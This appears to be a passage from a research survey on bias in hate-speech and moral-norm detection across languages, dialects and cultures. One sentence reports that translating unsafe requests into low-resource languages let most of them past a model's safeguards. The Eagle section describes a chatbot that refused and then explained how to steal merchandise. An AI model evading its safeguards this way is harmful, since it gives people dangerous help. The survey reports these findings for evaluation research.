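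*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports a more reassuring result from a joint test by AI safety institutes and other government bodies from Asia, Europe, Africa, Australia and Canada. They gave Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B harmful and harmless requests in ten languages, including Telugu, Farsi and Kiswahili. On average, people judged 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. The share of acceptable answers in every language was within about 10–15% of the share in English. On privacy, English did worse than the best of the other languages.

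This is compatible with the failures above mainly because the test measured whether a chatbot would help with crimes, privacy violations, copyright infringement or attempts to override its instructions. It did not cover hate speech or require the chatbots to label posts. A request for help with money laundering is also fairly explicit, so its purpose remains clearer in translation than that of an insult built on a Persian idiom.

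Vij and colleagues' prompts were also easier to read, since most were translations from English datasets, checked by native speakers, without the erratic spelling and language mixing of social media. They conclude that literal translation isn't enough and that prompts need adapting to each culture. The lower-resource languages in their study also have far more text online than Tigrinya or Afaan Oromo. Sabadin and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which translating unsafe requests into low-resource languages raised the share that got past a model's safeguards from under 1% to 79%.

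In a part of the joint evaluation that comes closer to speech detection, a third language model judged the same answers as the human annotators. It disagreed with them on 18.9% of the answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and less than 5% in four other languages. Most often, the model missed harmful information that the chatbot had given after a warning. Scarcity of text doesn't explain why Japanese had the highest rate, since Japanese text is plentiful.

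A gap of 10–15% in acceptable answers can mean that users of one language get unacceptable answers more than twice as often. If 90% of answers are acceptable in English and 78% in another language, the unacceptable share rises from 10% to 22%.

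## Dialect, reclaimed slurs and the identity of the speaker

Error rates also differ among people who write in the same language. Classifiers have flagged harmless posts more often when the posts mention gay people, use African American English or contain a reclaimed slur, a slur that members of the targeted group use without hostility.

### How harmless words come to signal abuse

A classifier learns which words tend to appear with which label. If most of the training comments that mention a group are insults, the group's name raises the score of any comment that contains it, even a friendly one.

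Dixon, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, traced this problem in a toxicity classifier trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Early versions gave unreasonably high scores to harmless statements such as "I am a gay man". The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. About 9.6% of comments were toxic, so Bayes' rule gives the probability that a comment containing "gay" was toxic:

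P(toxic | "gay") = 0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 = 0.58

The same calculation gives about 0.48 for "queer" and 0.11 for "black". By these figures, only about 640 comments in the data contained the word "gay", and roughly 270 of those were harmless, so the classifier had few examples of ordinary use to learn from. In a presentation on the problem, Jigsaw gave the example of "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today", which a naively trained model scored at 0.82 for toxicity.

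Dixon and colleagues then added 4,620 Wikipedia extracts that used such terms harmlessly to the training data, enough to bring each term's share of toxic examples down to the overall average. The classifier's AUC rose from 0.952 to 0.960 on test sentences built from templates and hardly changed on ordinary comments. Adding the same number of random extracts didn't help, so the improvement came from the choice of examples rather than the extra data.

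African American English (AAE) is a variety of English common among African Americans, with its own grammar and vocabulary. In 2019, *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* examined classifiers trained on five sets of tweets. All of them tended to label tweets in AAE as abusive at substantially higher rates than tweets in Standard American English.

The training labels help explain this. *Mitigating Racial Biases in Toxic Language Detection with an Equity-Based Ensemble Framework* (2021) examined the dataset that Davidson and colleagues released in 2017. Annotators had labelled 98% of its AAE tweets offensive or hateful, compared with 80% of those in standard English, which left only about a hundred acceptable AAE tweets out of nearly 4,900. The difference came entirely from the "offensive" label, since the share labelled hateful was slightly lower for AAE (4%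 compared with 6%). The dataset was built by searching for terms in a lexicon, which probably brought in many AAE tweets that used those terms casually.

The researchers in these studies didn't know who wrote the tweets. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021) explains that dialect is commonly estimated with a model trained on 60 million tweets and their locations. The results therefore apply to tweets that this model classifies as African American English, and some of the people who wrote them may not be Black.

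Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, reduced the bias with adversarial training. They trained a second model to predict a tweet's dialect from the classifier's internal representation, and trained the classifier to predict the label while making the dialect hard to detect. The false positive rate on AAE fell substantially, with little effect on overall performance. Replacing human annotators with language models doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. *Large Language Model Annotation Bias in Hate Speech Detection* examines how labels from GPT-4 and Llama-3 can lead to racial bias in the classifiers trained on them.

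### Measuring errors by group

The simplest check is to calculate the false positive rate separately for each group. Dixon and colleagues summarise the differences in one number:

false positive equality difference = Σ |FPR − FPRₜ|

FPR is the false positive rate for all comments, and FPRₜ is the rate for comments containing the term t. If the overall rate is 10% and the rates for three terms are 25%, 12% and 8%, the absolute differences add up to 0.15 + 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.19. A sum of zero would mean that every term's rate equaled the overall rate. The sum depends on the threshold, so a classifier can look fair at one threshold and biased at another.

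Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, avoid choosing a threshold by using AUC. They calculate it for three kinds of pair, each made up of one toxic and one harmless comment:

- Subgroup AUC compares toxic and harmless comments that both mention the group. A low value means the classifier can't tell them apart.
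- BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) compares toxic comments from the rest of the data with harmless comments that mention the group. A low value points to false positives for the group.
- BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) compares harmless comments from the rest of the data with toxic comments that mention the group. A low value points to missed abuse.

Suppose a classifier gives twelve comments these invented scores:

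| | Harmless comments | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|
| Mention gay people | 0.40, 0.65, 0.75 | 0.80, 0.85, 0.95 |
| All others | 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 | 0.60, 0.70, 0.90 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the false positive rate is 67% for comments that mention gay people and 0% for the others. Subgroup AUC is 1, because every toxic comment about gay people scores higher than every harmless one. BPSN AUC compares each harmless comment about gay people with each toxic comment from the second row. The toxic comment scores higher in six of the nine pairs, so BPSN AUC is 0.67. BNSP AUC is 1.

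The classifier therefore ranks comments about gay people correctly but scores all of them too high, so no single threshold works for both rows. A threshold of 0.75 would avoid flagging the harmless comments about gay people, but it would miss two of the three toxic comments about other subjects.

Borkan and colleagues point out that all these measures assume the labels are correct. This is a serious problem for dialect. If annotators wrongly label harmless AAE tweets toxic, a classifier that repeats their mistakes will appear to have a low false positive rate on AAE.

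The harm also depends on how a website uses the scores. If it removes high-scoring comments, inflated scores make it harder to discuss gay people on the site. Dixon and colleagues note that if moderators instead review every comment before publication, starting with the highest scores, harmless comments containing "gay" could appear sooner than other harmless comments.

### Reclaimed slurs

Reclaimed slurs are harder to handle than group names because the same sentence can be friendly from one person and hostile from another. A slur alone can also greatly raise a sentence's score, even when the sentence is positive, as in Fasching and Lelkes's experiment.

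Dorn, Kezar and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, built a test from statements containing reclaimed slurs. They replaced each slur with other slurs and had six annotators, recruited through a call for transgender and non-binary people, judge the resulting statements. According to *SLAyiNG* (2025), a dataset of queer slang, the open classifier Detoxify had an F1 of 0.25 on this test when the speaker belonged to the group the slur targets and 0.59 when the speaker did not. These scores probably overstate the difference in Detoxify's error rates, because harmful uses are likely to be rarer among speakers from the group, and F1 falls as harmful uses become rarer even if the error rates stay the same.

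In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) asked how far members of a group agree about its reclaimed slurs. They recruited 21 annotators from LGBTQIA+, Black and women's communities through Black in AI, Queer in AI and Women in ML, which are organisations for people who work in AI. The annotators judged 300 posts, 100 each for the n-word, the b-word and the f-word (the slur against gay men). Each post had six to nine annotators, all from a community that has reclaimed the slur.

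For each post, the annotators said whether the slur was reclaimed, whether it was derogatory, whom it was aimed at and in what context it appeared. They also said whether they would want a moderation model to report the post as hate speech, first supposing that the author belonged to the group and then supposing that the author didn't. The table shows Krippendorff's alpha for four of these questions:

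| Slur | Type of reclamation, if any | Derogatory or not | Report if author is in the group | Report if author is outside it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-word | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| B-word | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| N-word | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.17 | −0.06 |

Agreement was low on every question, even by the standards of hate speech datasets. The alpha of −0.06 for the n-word may be partly an artifact of the measure, which can be close to zero when nearly everyone gives the same answer. Some of the disagreement came from missing context. One annotator took a joke about women wanting "a lemonade moment" as a reference to Beyoncé, while another thought it was nonsense. The annotators also received no training, and several struggled to separate the two types of reclamation, pride in one's identity and camaraderie within the group.

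Interviews with seven of the annotators suggest that personal history also mattered. One trans interviewee considered the f-word reclaimed by gay men but not by trans people, so in their view belonging to the broader LGBTQIA+ community was not enough to make using it acceptable. Others had grown up outside the United States, where they had encountered different slurs or different uses of the same ones.

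Chance and colleagues then compared the annotators' answers with Perspective API's score for attacks on identity. For each post, they took the difference between the score and the share of annotators who wanted it reported, ignoring the sign, and averaged the differences:

| Slur | Average gap if author is in the group | Average gap if author is outside it |
|---|---|---|
| N-word | 0.42 | 0.14 |
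| B-word | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| F-word | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| All three | 0.30 | 0.22 |

Perspective's scores for posts with the n-word were close to what annotators wanted for non-Black authors but far from what they wanted for Black authors. None of these posts scored below 0.40. One post about getting drunk with friends scored 0.74 higher than the share of annotators who would report it if the author were Black.

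The n-word figures also show how much the author's identity mattered to the annotators. Perspective gives a post the same score whoever wrote it, so the difference between 0.42 and 0.14 must come from the annotators' answers. The share of annotators who wanted a post reported must have changed by at least 28 percentage points on average when they imagined a different author.

Some of the gap between Perspective's scores and the annotators' judgments is unavoidable with such small panels. If a whole community were evenly split over a post, the share of a random panel of six taking either side would differ from one half by 0.16 on average. The comparison also treats the scores as probabilities, an interpretation Hartmann and colleagues dispute. Neither problem explains why the gap for the n-word is three times as large for Black authors as for outsiders.

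Perspective also made mistakes unrelated to the author's identity. It gave a high score to a post about smoking 20 cigarettes at once, because the British slang for cigarettes is also a slur, and to a post that paraphrased a song by the rapper Noname.

The annotators all came from networks of people who work in AI, and Chance and colleagues don't claim that they represent their communities. Agreement was also uneven in a larger project, *MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026* (Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues, 2026), a competition to detect reclaimed LGBTQ+ slurs. For it, 165 native speakers labelled 4,983 posts, with five annotators per post. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.60 in Italian, 0.30 in Spanish and 0.16 in English. About half of these annotators were meant to be LGBTQ+, so the figures combine disagreement within the community with disagreement between its members and others. The Italian result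 suggests that people can agree fairly well on some collections of posts.

### Telling a classifier who is speaking

If the speaker's identity matters this much, an obvious remedy is to tell the classifier who is speaking. In *Who Speaks Matters*, Malik, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested how identity cues affect classifications. The figures here come from the 2024 version of the study, which used 3,000 English sentences, 600 of them hateful, and five identities: African American, British, Indian, Jamaican and Singaporean.

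The explicit cue was a phrase before the sentence, such as "The Indian person said". For the implicit cue, Llama-3-8B rewrote the sentence in a dialect. "Let's go eat food today" might gain the Hindi phrase *chalo na*, meaning "let's go". Each method produced 15,000 sentences. Four models then judged the originals and the altered versions, and Malik and colleagues counted how often the verdict changed. Averaged over the five identities, the results were:

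| Model | Verdict changed, explicit cue | Verdict changed, dialect cue |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 18.1% | 13.7% |
| Llama-3-70B | 3.3% | 11.1% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 11.4% | 21.4% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 2.0% | 9.6% |

Dialect changed more verdicts than explicitly stating the speaker's identity did in every model except Llama-3-8B. With that model, identifying the speaker as African American changed 24% of verdicts, and identifying the speaker as Singaporean changed 12%.

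Malik and colleagues conclude that larger and newer models are more robust. The two Llama models are the better evidence on size because they belong to the same generation. The larger one showed about four-fifths fewer changes from the explicit cue than the smaller one, but only about a fifth fewer from dialect. All four models are now old and current ones may be more robust, but these results suggest that dialect will be the harder problem.

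Most models were more likely to change a label from hateful to not hateful than the reverse, although the paper's introduction suggests the opposite. Among sentences that a model had originally labelled not hateful, versions marked as African American or Jamaican were more likely than the others to be relabelled hateful. Markers of this kind can therefore cause both missed hate speech and false positives.

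The dialect figures probably overstate the effect of dialect, because the rewriting sometimes changed the meaning. In one example, a sentence about wanting to shoot children became a British complaint that the young needed a "bashing". A changed verdict could be correct in such a case. Llama-3-8B also refused to rewrite 372 sentences and returned an apology. If Malik and colleagues counted these apologies as rewrites, they could account for up to a quarter of GPT-4-turbo's changed verdicts.

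The experiment had no neutral comparison, such as a paraphrase in standard English or the phrase "A person said". GPT-4-turbo changed its verdict on 10.5% of sentences in British dialect and 8.5% of those in African American dialect. Many of these changes may therefore come from unusual wording rather than prejudice against a particular group.

### Whether classifiers should know the author's identity

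The best argument for giving a classifier the author's identity is that some posts can't be judged without it. Annotators in the study by Chance and colleagues often changed their answer about the n-word when they imagined a different author. A classifier given only the text has to score the same words the same way whoever wrote them, so it will wrongly flag some friendly posts or miss some hostile ones. Ignoring identity also introduces a bias in practice, since Perspective in effect scored the n-word as if every author were an outsider.

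A platform could get some of this context from what people write about themselves. In one post from MultiPRIDE, a user greets "feminists" and "reds", and uses two Spanish slurs to greet gay people. The user's biography also uses one of those slurs to describe themselves, which makes it much more likely that the greeting is friendly.

It is less clear that software can make good use of such clues. In *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026) had the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 guess from a post and biography whether the author was affiliated with the LGBTQ+ community. They trained an encoder on these guesses and combined it with a second one that detected reclaimed slurs. The combined system had a macro-F1 of 0.88 in Italian and 0.64 in Spanish. A simpler classifier, which received the post and biography but no guess about identity, scored 0.90 and 0.67. The differences were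 not statistically significant, so inferring identity brought no measurable benefit. Both systems had the biography, so the comparison doesn't show whether the biography itself helped.

An author's identity was also a poor indicator of whether a post used a slur in a reclaimed way. DeepSeek classified about 40% of the Italian authors as affiliated with the community, but only 19% of the Italian posts contained a reclaimed use. Members of a group can also quote a slur, discuss it or use it to insult one another.

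Privacy is a stronger objection. A platform that applies different standards to different authors must know or guess each author's race, sexuality or gender. Chance and colleagues oppose predicting identity for this purpose because it supports surveillance, and Tedeschini and Fasulo acknowledge problems with consent, stereotyping and misclassification. In a country that punishes homosexuality, a leaked list of users classified as gay could endanger them even if the model is often wrong. Using dialect instead doesn't avoid the problem, since *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) warns that dialect can act as a proxy for race.

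Hate speech detectors carry some privacy risk even without such profiles. *Introducing the Privacy-HSD Trade-off* (2026) measured how far detection models make writers identifiable, and tested ways of altering texts to protect the writers' identities while keeping hate speech detectable. The experiments used limited sets of writers, and identifying one person among millions would be harder.

Letting users declare their identity would avoid secret profiling but encourage false claims. Anyone can write "proud gay man" in a biography, and people who post abuse would have a reason to do so if it lowered their scores. Checking the claims would require more personal information. Users who prefer to keep their sexuality private would still face the stricter standard.

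A declared identity can also count against the person who declares it. The explicit cues in the experiment by Malik and colleagues changed some verdicts even in the largest models, though they should have been irrelevant to most of the sentences. One person Chance and colleagues interviewed reported losing a Facebook Marketplace account because the word "trans" appeared in their biography.

On this evidence, the case for inferring identity automatically is weak. Doing so clearly reduces privacy, and it did not improve accuracy in the one direct test. A better first step is to use clues in the post more. In the study by Chance and colleagues, two of the features most closely associated with the decision to report a post were whether the slur seemed derogatory and whether the author aimed it at themselves. Classifiers still miss some of these clues even when they are plain. One author proudly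 used the b-word as a self-description and added "and I love it!", yet Perspective's score was 0.55 higher than the share of annotators who would report the post if it came from a member of the group.

Other posts contain no such clue, and a moderator may need the rest of the conversation to judge them. Moderators from the community concerned would probably recognise friendly uses more often than outsiders would, but the low agreement among Chance and colleagues' annotators suggests that the decision would often depend on which moderator read the post.

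## Judging whether speech is unethical or breaks a local norm

Speech can break a moral rule or a local norm in polite words, without a slur for a classifier to detect. Whether it does may depend on the speakers' ranks or family ties, their religion, the place and the occasion.

Suppose a manager praises a junior employee's report, and the employee replies, "Thank you, I'm really proud of how it turned out." *NORMDIAL* (Li, Subramanian and colleagues, 2023) compiles American and Chinese norms for situations like this. Under the American norm, a person of lower status should thank the senior person and accept the compliment gracefully, which the employee does. Under the Chinese norm, a fitting reply would mention one's own shortcomings and promise to learn from one's seniors, so by that standard the employee has taken too much credit.

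| Who replies to whom | Norm in force | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Junior employee to manager | American | Acceptable |
| Junior employee to manager | Chinese | Breach |
| Friend to friend of equal status | Chinese | The norm doesn't apply |

The words are identical in all three cases and are not abusive, so a toxicity classifier has nothing to detect. Even a model given both norms would still need information about where the conversation took place and who outranked whom.

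Speech can break a local norm without being immoral, as when someone takes too much credit, and many immoral remarks are polite. Researchers have often trained and tested models on a mixture of immoral and norm-breaking speech.

### Moral-judgment classifiers

Early work in this area trained models to predict people's moral judgments, with much of the material coming from two datasets. ETHICS has over 130,000 examples on justice, duty, virtue, utilitarianism and commonsense morality, according to *BengaliMoralBench* (Ridoy, Wasi and Tonmoy, 2025). Social Chemistry 101, released in 2020, has 292,000 "rules of thumb", according to *RENOVI* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2024). Each rule pairs an action with a judgment, as in "it is kind to protect the feelings of others".

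In *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), Jiang, Hwang and colleagues combined these with other datasets into a collection of 1.7 million judgments and used it to train Delphi, a language model with 11 billion parameters. Delphi labels "helping a friend" good and "helping a friend spread fake news" bad. The collection contains fewer than 1.7 million separate human judgments because the researchers added negated versions of many statements and reworded others, for example changing "eating pizza" to "ate pizza".

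Delphi's main reported accuracy was 92.8%, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3. The comparison is uneven because GPT-3 received no examples. With 30 examples in its prompt, GPT-3 reached 82.8%. The 92.8% is also a lenient measure because it appears to be the average share of Delphi's written answers that human raters found plausible. When Delphi had to classify actions as good, bad or a matter of personal discretion, it was right 80.4% of the time.

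Some of Delphi's mistakes were bizarre. It rated genocide as acceptable "if it creates jobs", and practising the drums as okay at 12:15 p.m. but rude at 12:30. It also made mistakes about local customs. It correctly rated greeting someone with a kiss on the cheek as normal in France and rude in Vietnam, but wrongly rated it as acceptable in Qatar. It rated eating with the left hand as normal in India and Sri Lanka, where many people find it offensive. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that Delphi mainly reflects American expectations.

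Most of these training examples describe conduct, but a speech detector has to judge the utterance itself. "I beat up people" describes something wrong, but the sentence could be a boast, a confession or a line from a novel. A platform that used a moral-judgment classifier without further training might flag all three.

### Average opinion as a moral verdict

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) argue in *A Word on Machine Ethics* that it is a category error to treat the average moral judgment as the correct one. In 1907, the statistician Francis Galton reported that the average of many guesses at an ox's weight came very close to the truth. Averaging works there, they argue, because the ox has a weight that anyone can check, while moral questions have no such answer. Most people in some parts of Europe hold prejudices against Roma, for example, and a model trained on their judgments could learn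 the same prejudices.

Talat and colleagues also object that moral views improve through debate, and a model's verdict leaves no room for it. Many Americans once defended slavery, for example, and that changed because others disagreed with them. Nobody is clearly responsible for the model's verdict either, since it comes from thousands of annotators who never saw the case. In the underlying datasets that include annotator demographics, most annotators were white and lived in the United States.

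In a later version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues reply that Delphi only describes what people think. They compare it to the World Values Survey, which reports moral opinions from many countries without endorsing them, and they reject using Delphi for real decisions. Talat and colleagues had also argued that conflicting judgments can't form a coherent moral system. Jiang and colleagues answer that moral philosophers routinely start from conflicting intuitions and work towards consistent principles. Following the philosopher John Rawls, they think a complete system would need to correct common opinion with principles such as equal rights.

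One test checked Delphi against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights by pairing 38 rights from it with 213 social groups. Delphi's answers did not affirm that the group had the right in 1.3% of cases overall, and in 6.1% of cases for groups defined by socio-economic status, such as homeless people. Changing the wording from "have the right" to "should have the right" reduced the overall figure to 0.2%, so some of the failures may have reflected how the world is rather than how it ought to be.

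The reply about conflicting intuitions is sound, but the survey comparison is only partly convincing. A survey reports what share of people in a particular country hold a view, while Delphi just answers "it's rude". Its online demo received more than four million queries, and people who ask whether an action is wrong probably want a verdict rather than a survey result. The defence also covers only research use. If a platform removed posts because of Delphi's verdicts, the predicted majority view would become a rule, and someone would have to decide which population's majority to use.

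### Detecting a breach in four steps

Later systems work from written norms, so the question is whether an utterance breaks a particular rule. The work has four steps, which the employee's reply illustrates:

1. Collect norms. The list has to include the one about answering a senior person's praise.
2. Decide which norms apply. The system has to establish that the employee is replying to a compliment, that the manager has higher status, and that the office follows the Chinese norm.
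3. Judge adherence. The employee expressed pride and mentioned no shortcomings, so the reply breaks the norm.
4. Explain the verdict. The explanation names the norm and the words that broke it, which lets a person check the first three steps.

In *NORMSAGE*, Fung and colleagues (2022) automated the first step by giving GPT-3 short extracts from conversations and prompting it to propose norms. They used a second prompt to check whether each norm was correct, and a third to check whether the conversation followed it, contradicted it or was unrelated to it. After they discarded low-scoring norms and near-duplicates, more than 20,000 remained. The third prompt can also detect violations of any norm on the list, with an AUC of 94.6%.

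Much of the material came from television, which is a doubtful source of norms. For example, a rule that Indian hosts should keep offering food to guests who decline it came from *Outsourced*, a show about an American salesman sent to India. GPT-3 both proposed the norms and checked them, so a stereotype in a script could pass if the model also reproduced it. People familiar with both cultures in a pair matched norms to the right culture about 80% of the time, but they could also have matched a familiar stereotype correctly.

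Li and colleagues tested the third step. They had ChatGPT write 4,231 conversations based on American and Chinese norms, then label each turn as following the norm, violating it or irrelevant to it. Annotators corrected the labels in 200 conversations per language. ChatGPT had found 99% of the violations in English and 86% in Chinese, but only 51% of the turns it flagged in English and 54% in Chinese broke a norm. Many of the others led up to a later violation.

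*RENOVI* covers Chinese norms and adds two tasks, estimating how much harm a breach does and rewriting the utterance to repair it. The dataset contains 512 conversations written by people and 8,746 written by ChatGPT. Its results suggest that identifying which kind of norm an utterance involves is harder than judging whether the utterance breaks it. The people who checked the labels agreed less on the kind of norm (a kappa of 0.55) than on whether it was broken (0.68). A small Chinese BERT model trained on both sets of conversations had an F1 of 0.60 for identifying the norm and 0.70 for detecting a violation, though the first task has more possible answers. Raters judged that 87% of ChatGPT's rewritten utterances resolved the violation, compared with 96% of those written by people.

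All the models in these three studies are very old, so their error rates are weak evidence of how current models perform. The scene-setting errors are still worth testing for, because any system that judges a conversation turn by turn could make them.

### Cultural Compass

Cheng, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Compass*, apply norm-violation detection to chatbots' replies. They begin with a taxonomy that describes each norm along six dimensions, in three groups:

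| Group | Dimension | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual frame | Cultural context | The country or community that has the norm |
| Contextual frame | Situational context | Whether it holds generally or only in some situations, such as tipping in a restaurant |
| Contextual frame | Interactional context | Whether it applies between people, between a person and an AI, or both |
| Specification | Domain of conduct | Whether it concerns behaviour, belief or language |
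| Specification | Mode of articulation | Whether its wording commands something or describes a practice |
| Enforcement | Basis of adherence | Whether people follow it because of law or social pressure |

The interactional context matters most for the tests. A chatbot can break a norm about table manners only by giving someone bad advice, but a Canadian norm against raising a person's wealth or politics uninvited also applies to the chatbot's own conversation.

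The categories are not always easy to apply. Under one Chilean norm, slight lateness is acceptable at social gatherings but not at business meetings. Cheng and colleagues classify this norm as general, although its standard depends on the situation.

Their pipeline has four steps. First, they write 40 prompts for each norm. They combine four kinds of request, such as asking for a recommendation or an explanation, with five scenarios, and write each combination with and without the country's name. Two scenarios concern norms between people. In one, the user challenges the norm, and in the other, the user asks something that requires knowledge of it. Two more concern norms between a person and an AI. One encourages the chatbot to break the norm, and the other requires the chatbot to follow it. The fifth scenario is a control in which the norm is irrelevant.

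The second step is to collect the chatbot's replies. In the third, a language model identifies the norms relevant to each prompt, and in the fourth, another language model checks whether the reply violates any of them. A reply violates a norm between people only if it encourages, validates or justifies breaking that norm, while a violation of a norm between a person and an AI requires that the chatbot itself break it.

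One norm in their data is that a guest in Egypt should leave a little food on the plate, as a sign of abundance and of appreciation for the host. If a user asks how to behave at dinner with Egyptian friends and the chatbot recommends finishing everything, the reply violates the norm. The same advice might not violate it if the user were asking about a restaurant.

Cheng and colleagues tested three models in May and June 2025, using norms from NormAd, an existing dataset that covers 75 countries. The table shows the share of replies that violated a norm:

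| Model | Between people, no country named | Between people, country named | Person and AI, no country named | Person and AI, country named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2 Flash | 22% | 16% | 23% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 15% | 11% | 12% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4% | 7% | 5% | 6% |

Naming the country produced a clear improvement only for Gemini, and only on norms between people. Claude's rates rose slightly, but each figure comes from a single run.

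All three models had lower violation rates for several Western countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Sweden and New Zealand, than for countries such as China and South Korea. The models may have learned Western norms better. They may also default to Western behavior, which would satisfy an American norm even when the prompt didn't indicate the country, but would break some Korean norms.

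A third possibility is that the judging models caused part of the gap. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that human experts did not check the models' decisions. A model with little information about Korean norms could miss violations or flag violations where there are none, so the true gap between countries could be larger or smaller than the measured one.

### Scenarios from Bangladesh

Ridoy and colleagues tested moral judgment on 3,000 one-sentence scenarios about life in Bangladesh, written by 30 local native Bengali speakers. Half of the scenarios are ethical and half are unethical. The topics include rickshaw fares, behaviour during power cuts, dowry negotiations and religious charity. Each scenario is categorised as virtue (a person's character), commonsense (unwritten social rules) or justice (fairness and rights).

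In a pilot with 500 statements, the writers often disagreed about whether behaviour was unethical or merely socially undesirable. Workshops and clearer guidelines raised their agreement (kappa) from 0.61 to 0.87. Writers also had to avoid words that would give the answer away, and reviewers removed items on which people still disagreed, so the benchmark tests clear cases in neutral language.

The models received no examples. Because the two labels are equally common, guessing would give 50% accuracy:

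| Model | Commonsense | Justice | Virtue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 91.2% | 80.4% | 89.7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 89.3% | 86.3% | 89.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79.1% | 81.2% | 80.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.2% | 79.2% | 70.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 70B | 60.3% | 54.0% | 60.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 51.1% | 49.7% | 51.3% |

Gemma 2 9B beat two models with 70 billion parameters on commonsense and virtue, so size alone doesn't explain the ranking. Llama 3.2 1B had an F1 of only 0.34 on justice, which suggests it gave nearly every scenario the same label. The models often failed to recognise dutiful acts towards relatives as virtuous, and accepted decisions biased against women.

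The test set-up affected some scores as much as the choice of model did. When Ridoy and colleagues varied the temperature, a setting that controls randomness in a model's answers, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on virtue was 55–57%, compared with 70% in the main results. Writing the instructions in Bengali raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on justice by five points and lowered its accuracy on virtue by six.

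Ridoy and colleagues attribute many errors to a lack of cultural knowledge. This is plausible, but it is hard to separate from the models' weak grasp of Bengali. About half of the scenarios are specific to Bangladesh, so comparing error rates on those with error rates on the rest would test the explanation directly. None of the models is current, and newer ones may do much better.

### Unethical utterances from real chatbot conversations

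Invented scenarios may differ from what people and chatbots write. The Eagle dataset instead uses real ChatGPT conversations that users chose to share. Kaneko, Bollegala and Baldwin, in *An Ethical Dataset from Real-World Interactions Between Users and Large Language Models*, kept the English conversations, which contained 731,753 utterances. GPT-3.5 flagged 4,060 of these as unethical, and GPT-4 confirmed 2,452, or about one in 300 of all the utterances. Using the cheaper GPT-3.5 first reduced the cost from an estimated $7,200 to $70.

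An utterance can have several labels. Immorality was the most common label, with 1,548 utterances, followed by toxic language (1,078), social bias (1,004) and opinion bias (831). Each utterance comes with the preceding conversation because a judge often needs that context. In one example, a chatbot refuses to give information about illegal activities and then explains how to steal large amounts of merchandise. Kaneko and colleagues count such replies as unethical despite the refusal.

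For each label, four doctoral students checked 100 utterances from the dataset and 100 from outside it. Precision was between 81% and 88%, and recall between 80% and 85%. The precision is reassuring, but the true recall may be much lower than reported. For immorality, a precision of 81% and a recall of 83% imply that the students found about 17 immoral utterances among the 100 from outside the dataset. If the rest of the log were similar, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 would have missed more than 100,000 immoral utterances, and the true recall would be about 1%.

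The outside sample may have contained an unusually high number of difficult cases, such as utterances that GPT-3.5 flagged but GPT-4 rejected. Either way, Eagle is better evidence of the kinds of unethical things ChatGPT said than of how often it said them.

### A direction for right and wrong inside the model

Models may also misjudge foreign customs because of how they represent right and wrong. *The discordance between embedded ethics and cultural inference in large language models* (Ramezani and Xu, 2025) tests this possibility in 12 fairly small open models from the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families.

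The researchers first gave each model ethical and unethical sentences from ETHICS and recorded the vector h that the model computed at the last token. They then trained a classifier of the same form as an encoder's final layer to separate the two kinds of sentence. Its weights, θ, define a direction in the model's internal space. Vectors that point more strongly in this direction resemble those of ethical sentences. In the middle layers of Llama 3.1 8B, the classifier was right about 82% of the time, so the model represents the difference between the two kinds. People in the United States, Canada and Great Britain labeled the sentences, so the direction reflects their judgments.

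Next, Ramezani and Xu gave the models 1,818 questions about everyday etiquette from NormAd. In one, Emily brings flowers to a friend's house and presents them with both hands, which is acceptable in Lebanon. For each question, the researchers calculated how closely h pointed along θ:

alignment = (θ · h) / (|θ| |h|)

They compared this with the model's tendency to answer wrongly. For acceptable customs, they measured that tendency as log(p(no) / p(yes)), which rises as the model becomes more likely to reject the custom.

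Models tended to reject acceptable customs that were poorly aligned with the ethical direction. In most models, this correlation was stronger after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow instructions and match human preferences. It went from −0.30 to −0.55 in Llama 2 13B, from −0.40 to −0.64 in Llama 3.1 8B, and from −0.50 to −0.70 in Mistral 7B. It hardly changed in Llama 2 7B, and the Gemma models showed no consistent pattern. Customs from North America, Europe and Central Asia were the best aligned, and those from South Asia, Latin America and sub-Saharan Africa were the worst.

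Ramezani and Xu conclude that the models make errors about customs partly because they apply a Western idea of ethics. The etiquette questions are weak evidence for this because they omitted the country, and a model can't infer that a question concerns Lebanon if nothing in it indicates that.

A second test avoids this problem with 1,227 multiple-choice questions that name the culture. In five of the six instruction-tuned models, the wrong answers the model chose were better aligned with the ethical direction than the correct answers it rejected.

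The researchers also added a multiple of θ to the internal vectors of Llama 2 13B. The model then rejected fewer acceptable customs but approved more unacceptable ones, and its F1 improved overall. Lowering a threshold for approval would also reduce the first error and increase the second, so θ may represent approval in general rather than ethics in particular. Ramezani and Xu acknowledge that other concepts might explain the errors better, and suggest testing them.

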